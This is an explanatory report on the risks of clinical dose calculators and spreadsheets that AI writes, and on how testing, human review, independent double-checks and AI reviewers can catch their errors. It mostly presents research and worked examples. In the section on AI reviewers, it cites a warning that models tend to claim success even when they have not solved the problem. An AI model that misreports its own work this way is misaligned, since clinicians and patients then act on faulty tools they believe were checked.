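Other research also suggests that doctors don't simply adopt what AI tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for traces of a chatbot's assessments in doctors' notes. They couldn't reliably tell from the notes which doctors had the chatbot's help. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors mostly agreed.

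*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources. Physicians who had the model evidently got little of that benefit, perhaps because they trusted it too little or didn't know how to ask it good questions.

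Too little trust in a calculator can also cause errors. Suppose a doctor gets 4% of doses wrong when working by hand, and checks each of the calculator's doses that way. If the calculator is wrong for 1% of patients, and the doctor's mistakes are independent of the calculator's, the calculator will be right in about 80% of their disagreements. A doctor who always overrules it will cause more errors than they prevent. If the calculator is wrong for 10% of patients, it will be right in only about 27% of disagreements, and the doctor's dose should usually be preferred.

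The ward doctor doesn't know which of these calculators is on the computer. If the answers disagree, the sensible response is to work the dose out again, whichever one seems more trustworthy.

### Why a calculator is different from advice

The trials show that clinicians sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes ignore good advice, but they can't show how often a clinician would accept a wrong number from an AI-written calculator.

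Clinicians can weigh diagnostic advice against their own opinion, but they usually have no answer of their own to compare with a calculator's, because people use one to avoid doing the calculation themselves. A nurse who enters a weight and reads off 11.25 millilitres may have no other figure in mind. So clinicians probably accept a calculator's answers more readily than the clinical officers in Kenya accepted red alerts.

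Advice also comes with reasons that a doctor can argue with, such as a symptom that doesn't fit, while a calculator gives only a number. Somebody has to open the formulas to find out where the number came from, and a colleague who gets the file by email may not know that AI wrote them. That colleague's trust would then depend, not on their view of AI, but on what they think of spreadsheets and of the doctor who sent the file.

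Clinicians can test a calculator in advance and so have a reason to trust it, whereas nobody can test advice about a patient who hasn't arrived yet. High trust in a calculator is therefore not a problem in itself, but it becomes one when the clinician hasn't tested it.

### Errors that don't look like errors

Without a test, the main protection is that somebody notices a strange answer. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) measured how well this works by giving students an on-screen calculator that sometimes showed wrong answers. They counted students as suspicious if they retyped the problem or gave the right answer despite the calculator.

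The wrong answers were 15% too high in the first experiment and 120% too high in the second, which had different students. The table covers only students who used the calculator, and only the two problems that appeared in both experiments.

| Problem | Right answer | Suspicious when 15% too high | Suspicious when 120% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grandmother's age | 52 | 21% | 61% |
| The price of one unit of a university course | $563.83 | 7% | 15% |

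With the larger error, the calculator gave the grandmother's age as about 114. It gave the price of the course unit as about $1,240, and most students accepted that price. About three-quarters also accepted 3.45 as the answer to 0.5 × 0.9, even though the product has to be less than 1.

Some students got the first two problems as stories about a grandmother and a tuition bill, while others got only the arithmetic. A larger error didn't significantly increase suspicion by itself, but it did when students had the story, presumably because they knew how old grandmothers get. Students who were better with numbers were also more suspicious. In a third experiment, the chance to win a gift card improved students' scores on the maths questions but didn't make them more suspicious of the calculator.

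Clinicians are probably better able than these students to spot a wrong answer. They work with real patients, many are good with numbers, and they know what a normal dose looks like. The students also had good reason to trust a calculator, since ordinary ones are almost never wrong. But most people think of spreadsheets the same way, and a clinician may not distinguish Excel's reliable arithmetic from the formulas that AI wrote.

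Large errors are easier to notice than small ones. If the ward doctor's spreadsheet had the strength of the liquid as 2.4 milligrams per millilitre instead of 24, it would show 112.5 millilitres for an 18-kilogram child, and a nurse would surely question that. If it had 20 instead of 24, it would show 13.5 millilitres, which is a fifth too much but looks like an ordinary dose.

Large funding errors can also be easier to notice than small ones. Thorne and Collins describe how Sutter County in California received about $105 million in state education funding in 2026 instead of $25 million, because a row had shifted in a spreadsheet. The county noticed the extra money and returned it. It might not have noticed an extra 15%, less than $4 million, because that could have looked like a normal increase in a good year.

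To notice a strange dose, clinicians also need a sense of what is normal, which they get partly from doing the calculation themselves. A clinician who always uses the calculator may gradually lose that sense without realising it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which students who had practised with unlimited help from a language model did worse in a later exam without it, and didn't recognise the decline. It is unknown whether the same happens to experienced clinicians who use a dose calculator.

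With some calculators, the patient's response gives clinicians another chance to discover an error. A patient who takes too much insulin may have low blood glucose within hours, although a skipped meal could cause that too. Risk scores provide hardly any of the detailed feedback that experts need to judge their own accuracy.

Suppose a calculator shows a ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke of 8% for patients whose true risk is 10%. Out of 100 such patients, the doctor would expect eight to have one and about ten would, but chance alone commonly moves the actual number up or down by three. Someone would have to follow about 1,500 of these patients for ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting the error by the usual statistical standard.

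Treatment makes the comparison even harder. Patients who score above the threshold may start taking statins and have fewer heart attacks, so even an accurate calculator would appear to have overestimated their risk.

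## Whether checking can keep up with AI-written code

People can rarely tell from patients' outcomes that a calculator is faulty, so somebody needs to find the fault before anyone relies on the tool. Software companies do this partly by having several people read the code slowly. AI can now write code in minutes that takes those people hours to read.

### How a code inspection works

Michael Fagan developed code inspection in the 1970s, and Panko recommends it for spreadsheets. A team of three to eight people first meets to agree on ground rules and roles. Someone then takes the team through the program line by line, so that everyone understands what each part is for. If a team inspected the ward doctor's spreadsheet, a colleague could ask at this point where the dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram came from.

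Each member then reads the code alone and notes suspected errors. The team pools these notes, decides which errors are real and rates how serious they are, but leaves the repairs for later. Companies now usually handle this stage online, because waiting for a meeting used to delay the results. Finally, the team writes a record of the inspection, and somebody tracks each error until it is fixed.

Records from tens of thousands of inspections show that people check code best at about 100 lines an hour, and that after about an hour they tire and find far fewer errors. Even teams typically find only 60% to 80% of the errors in a piece of code.

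Suppose an AI model takes a few minutes to write a 600-line web app that calculates a dose. One person would need six one-hour sittings to read it properly. If three people each read all of it, they would need 18 hours in total, excluding meetings.

Panko expects that spreadsheet builders will need to spend 20% to 40% of their development effort on testing. That guideline makes sense only when building is slow. Ong and colleagues' injection calculator took about 15 minutes to build. If testing made up 40% of the total time for a calculator built that quickly, it would last ten minutes, which is enough to read about 17 lines of code.

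Researchers don't yet know the right reading speed for spreadsheets. At the pace of the students in Panko's 1999 experiment, about 20 formulas in 45 minutes, a colleague could read the ward doctor's two formulas in five minutes. A doctor who asks AI for a small spreadsheet instead of a web app therefore gets a tool that is much easier to check, even if both would calculate the same dose.

### Whether people review AI-written code less

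Most of the evidence comes from software developers. They usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that other people can read and comment on before the change becomes part of the program.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests in the same open-source projects over the same period. Nobody else commented on or reviewed 79.0% of the accepted changes that people made with an AI agent, compared with 19.8% of those made without AI. The gap was widest among people who had not contributed code to the project before, at 87% with AI and 23% without.

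But when an AI agent submitted changes under its own account, fewer than 2% of the accepted changes went without human feedback. Reviewers may check less carefully when a person's name is on a change because they assume that person has already checked it. If so, a nurse who gets a spreadsheet from a doctor could easily make the same assumption. The researchers didn't test this explanation or compare the kinds of task involved, and they suspect that people used AI mostly for easy changes that needed little review.

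Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the same collection of pull requests and found that people took part in reviewing AI-written and human-written changes almost equally often. In projects with both kinds of change, a person commented on 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. They counted silent approvals as no review, which probably helps explain why their figure for human-written changes is so far below the 80% in Gao and colleagues' results.

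People's role in those reviews differed more. Of the changes that were reviewed, 25% of the human-written ones had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of the AI-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

One company's records suggest that the amount of code matters more than who wrote it. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per person. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

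| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Yet AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get through review. Reviewers apparently had too much code to read, regardless of who or what wrote it.

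Developers later undid about the same share of changes as before, so the thinner reviews caused no obvious jump in faults. But He et al. acknowledge that this measure misses many defects. Developers would not undo a wrong dose formula, for example, unless someone noticed it.

When people do review AI-written code, they seem to check it at least as closely as human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but slightly more comments on AI-written changes.

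Some research on defects in AI-written code concerns security. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite an evaluation of 1,689 AI-written programs, about 40% of which contained known kinds of vulnerability. The evaluation used tasks based on common security weaknesses and models that are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary requests today. A security flaw matters much less in a spreadsheet on one ward computer than in a web app that stores patients' details.

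A doctor building a calculator alone has no reviewer unless they ask for one, so it matters how people check AI-written code. Experienced programmers often check it closely. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study in which 75% of participants said they read every line. People without that experience seem to check less.

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who vibe code, divided equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it. The only people who said they never do were non-developers. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, but the non-developers were more likely to say they gave up on debugging because they couldn't understand it.

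The differences between groups disappeared once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for coding habits. People who spent more time writing code without AI checked AI-written code more often, and most clinicians presumably write no code themselves. However, only 28% of the non-developers used vibe coding for work, and skipping a check on a hobby project does little harm. In *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review of blogs, forums and technical reports by the same researchers, skipping checks was the most common approach to quality, at 36%.

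None of these studies covers clinicians, and no known study has measured how often clinicians read or test the code that AI writes for them. The closest evidence is the opinions of six participants in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), who tried a coding agent that builds clinical AI models. They liked working with it but said that such models need extensive external testing before clinical use. The non-developers in Fawzy and colleagues' study also knew that AI-written code could be fragile, but some never checked it.

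### A hundred hand-built tools and a thousand AI-written ones

A made-up example shows how AI could produce more calculators than people can check, even if it makes far fewer errors than they do. Suppose clinicians at a group of hospitals build 100 calculators by hand, each with 12 formulas. At Panko's laboratory error rate of 3.9% per cell, the chance that a calculator contains at least one error is 1 − 0.961¹², or 38%, so about 38 of the 100 are faulty. If a colleague checks them all and catches 63% of the faulty ones, about 14 faulty calculators remain.

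Suppose AI gets formulas wrong at a tenth of that rate, and the clinicians produce ten times as many calculators. The chance that a calculator contains an error falls to 1 − 0.9961¹², or 4.6%, so about 46 of the 1,000 are faulty. If nobody checks the calculators, the hospitals have more than three times as many faulty ones as before.

Checking would still help but would take much longer. The times below assume the pace of Panko's students, which was 27 minutes per 12 formulas.

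| | 100 hand-built tools | 1,000 AI-written tools |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tools before checking | 38 | 46 |
| Faulty tools after one colleague checks them all | 14 | 17 |
| Time needed to check them all | 45 hours | 450 hours |
| Checking time for each faulty tool caught | About 2 hours | About 16 hours |

If the hospitals can spare only 45 hours, the colleague can check 100 of the 1,000 AI-written tools and will catch about three of the 46 faulty ones. The work is also duller when the colleague finds a fault every 16 hours instead of every couple of hours, so the colleague may start to skim.

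The example's tenfold changes in errors and output are invented. The error formula treats mistakes as independent, although AI may repeat the same mistake in many tools. The 63% is the share of individual errors that Panko's students found. Some hand-built tools would contain more than one error, so closer to 16 than 14 would remain faulty. The example also ignores how many patients each tool serves. If the 1,000 tools serve ten times as many patients, any one patient is less likely than before to get a number from a faulty tool.

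Hospitals short of time could check the most dangerous tools first. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi propose four criteria for sorting tools into risk tiers: whether a tool uses patient data, how directly it affects treatment, whether the clinician can verify its output, and how many people it affects. The criterion that raises the most concern determines the tier. A tool goes into the top tier if it directly influences treatment and a clinician may act on its output without verifying it.

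The ward doctor's spreadsheet would belong in that tier if nurses give the dose without working it out themselves. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi want engineers to write and validate the code in that tier. That seems excessive for two formulas, but it makes sense to check the spreadsheet first.

### Tests with known answers

People can check whether code works without reading it, by entering values for which they already know the right answer and comparing that answer with the tool's output. Programmers call the known answer a test oracle.

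Panko thought this method would be difficult to use on spreadsheets. Each calculation can need a dozen or more kinds of test value, and three inputs with a dozen kinds each would give 1,728 combinations. Business forecasts are also hard to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

A dose calculator is much easier to test. The ward doctor's spreadsheet has one input that changes with every patient, and anyone with the official dosing information can work out the right answer on paper. For a published formula, there may also be a worked example to test against, such as the 87-year-old man whose creatinine clearance should be about 25. Published answers can be wrong, as many in MedCalc-Bench were, so using more than one source is safer.

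The tests below would suit a corrected version of the ward doctor's spreadsheet, which uses a dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram, a liquid containing 24 milligrams per millilitre and a maximum dose of 1,000 milligrams. A child reaches the maximum dose at 66.7 kilograms.

| Enter | The sheet should show | Fault the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 18 kg | 11.25 ml | Wrong dose or strength |
| 66 kg | 41.25 ml | Maximum starts at too low a weight |
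| 67 kg | 41.67 ml | Maximum starts at too high a weight |
| 90 kg | 41.67 ml | No maximum |
| 18 kg, after changing the strength to 48 mg/ml | 5.63 ml | Old strength still in the formula |
| Nothing | A request for a weight | Blank cell counts as zero |
| −18 | An error message | No check for impossible weights |
| The words "eighteen kilos" | An error message | No check for text |
| 3,500 | An error message | No check for a weight in grams |

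The sheet is tested at 66 and 67 kilograms because mistakes often occur at boundaries. If the AI applied the maximum only to children over 70 kilograms, the sheet would be right at 18 and 90 kilograms, but at 67 it would show 41.88 millilitres instead of 41.67. That difference is harmless, but it reveals a fault that would make the dose 5% too high at 70 kilograms.

The last test matters because staff may record a baby's weight in grams. If they entered 3,500 and the sheet had no maximum dose, it would show more than 2,000 millilitres, which nobody would give to a baby. The maximum can make this error look more believable by reducing the result to 41.67 millilitres, which is a normal dose for a large teenager but 19 times the right dose for a 3.5-kilogram baby.

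No test of this kind catches the error when a nurse enters 40 for a child who weighs 40 pounds, because 40 kilograms is also a possible weight. The sheet could include a field for the child's age and flag any weight that is unusual for that age.

The nine tests take only a few minutes in total, and longer code adds hardly any time. A 600-line web app that calculates the same dose needs the same nine tests, plus a few for faults such as leaving an old answer on the screen. The doctor can rerun them each time AI changes the tool. Testing, unlike reading the code, can therefore keep up with AI as long as the tool has few inputs and somebody knows the right answers.

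The doctor shouldn't be the only person who works out the expected answers, because a doctor who forgot the maximum dose will expect 56.25 millilitres for a 90-kilogram patient. A pharmacist who works them out from the official dosing information is more likely to notice the limit.

Writing the tests before asking for the tool, which programmers call test-driven development, may also help. Fawzy and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that it can help limit the scope of AI-written code, but that few people combine it with AI. A clinician might benefit most before any code exists, because looking up the right dose for a 90-kilogram teenager would probably remind them to include the maximum dose in the request.

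AI agents often write tests themselves. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 public projects whose creators described them as vibe-coded and found tests in 52.8% of them, compared with 57.0% of otherwise similar projects and around 90% of popular ones. The share among vibe-coded projects is rising, and reached 72.2% for those begun in October or November 2026. But tests were present in only five of the 24 projects written mainly in HTML, the language of simple web pages, and many home-made calculators are such pages.

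Hora and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the tests. If a model writes both the code and the tests from a request that leaves out the maximum dose, the tests may well use 56.25 millilitres as the expected result at 90 kilograms, and the model will then report that every test passed.

Medical physicists disagree about whether AI-written software needs special checks. In a debate titled *AI‐coded radiation therapy software requires unique quality assurance*, Yi Wang argues that it doesn't, because testers can't tell from a program's behaviour whether AI wrote it. The opposing side argues that special checks would allow clinics to use such software safely. Wang is right about tests like the nine above, since 11.25 millilitres is the correct answer whoever wrote the formula. But Wang's argument relies on the checks clinical software already has to pass, and a spreadsheet a doctor makes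 between patients may not go through any.

### What hospitals know about second checks

Many hospitals require a second person to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital.

The hospital's rules required a second check for 3,563 of those doses, and the nurses did one in some form for more than 93% of them. The second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1.0%. Nearly all the other checks were "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that may influence the second, for example by saying "it should be 11.25 millilitres" before the second nurse looked at the syringe.

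The required checks made no clear difference. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. For the other 1,577 doses, nurses chose to do a second check 416 times, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Perhaps people check more attentively when they have decided that a check is worthwhile, or perhaps nurses who do optional checks are more careful in general. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works.

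*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), by Koyama, Westbrook and colleagues, had already reviewed the wider evidence and found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link and one reported only how often staff followed the rules. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. In its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, agreed that good studies were lacking but argued that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. That is reasonable, because most of the studies either measured checks that weren't independent or didn't record whether they were.

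Staff also skip parts of the check. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff preparing an opioid dose were supposed to complete seven double-check items, but the median participant completed one. The most common item was checking the dosage, which 48% did. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why this happens, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. A doctor asking a busy colleague to look over a spreadsheet will face most of the same obstacles.

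These studies concern single doses at the bedside, so they can't show how well a second person would check a calculator, but they do suggest how to ask for the check. If the ward doctor sends a pharmacist the finished spreadsheet with a note that it gives 11.25 millilitres for an 18-kilogram child, the pharmacist is primed to expect that answer. The doctor could instead send only the name of the medicine, the strength of the liquid and a list of weights. The pharmacist would work out the doses without seeing the spreadsheet, and the two would compare answers. If the doctor had forgotten to put the maximum dose in the spreadsheet, the answers would disagree at 90 kilograms.

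Independently checking a calculator should also take less time overall than independently checking each dose at the bedside. In Westbrook and colleagues' study, a second check took 6.4 minutes on average, so checking 500 doses would take about 53 hours. A pharmacist might need an hour to work out a good set of test answers for the spreadsheet, but only once for each version. Somebody would still have to check at the bedside that the right child gets the right medicine.

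### AI as a reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired after an hour, so it could keep up with almost any amount of AI-written code. The company in He and colleagues' study was already using automated reviews on 84% of pull requests, but the study didn't measure what those reviews caught. At a conference in October 2025, the Microsoft researcher Gulwani said that Excel's new AI agent can inspect its own results and fix errors, but the summary of his talk includes no figures.

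AI reviewers are probably most useful for errors that are visible in the code itself. A model could flag a formula that uses the wrong cell, treats a blank weight as zero or mixes up hydrocortisone and cortisone. Duma and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which automated reviewers handled simple changes more reliably than those that required a wider understanding of the program. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gap may be smaller now.

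*Twelve quick tips for AI-assisted coding in science* warns that models tend to claim success even when they haven't solved the problem, and advises testing the result independently. It also recommends a human reviewer alongside any AI one, because people often notice different things, especially about the subject and the setting. For example, a pharmacist may know that the ward has just switched to a different strength of a liquid medicine, which a model couldn't learn from the code.

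An AI reviewer is least likely to help when it misreads a request in the same way as the model that wrote the code. For example, a reviewer given only the request for "a kidney function calculator" could approve a correct CKD-EPI formula for a ward that needs Cockcroft-Gault. A model that checks its own work may also repeat its mistake, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Nusrat's test.

An AI reviewer can lose much of its benefit if it shares misreadings with the AI that wrote the code. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of AI-written calculators contain an error and the reviewer catches 90% of those errors, leaving 0.4% of calculators faulty. If half the errors are shared misreadings that the reviewer never catches, and it still catches 90% of the others, 2.2% remain faulty, more than five times as many.

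Using a different model for the review won't necessarily help when the missing fact was never in the request. The doctor could give the reviewing model the medicine's official dosing information instead of the original request, and ask it to list every limit that the spreadsheet doesn't apply. The doctor would then need to check that list against the document.

Software can also audit spreadsheets without relying on an AI model's judgment. Cheng describes a method that classifies each cell by the type of value it can hold, such as text, a date or a number, and flags formulas that combine types wrongly. It considers all the values a cell might hold, not just the current one, and works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the formula. Cheng's company sells spreadsheet tools. The paper's 50 test cases measure how the approach helps AI models read spreadsheets, not how many errors it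 finds. The method could warn the ward doctor that someone might type text into the weight cell, but it couldn't detect a missing maximum dose, because a formula without one is still valid.

Gulwani argues that AI agents should ask users the right questions at the right time. Before writing any formulas, a model could ask the ward doctor whether the medicine has a maximum dose. The doctor could then look it up, and nobody would have to discover later that the calculator had left it out.
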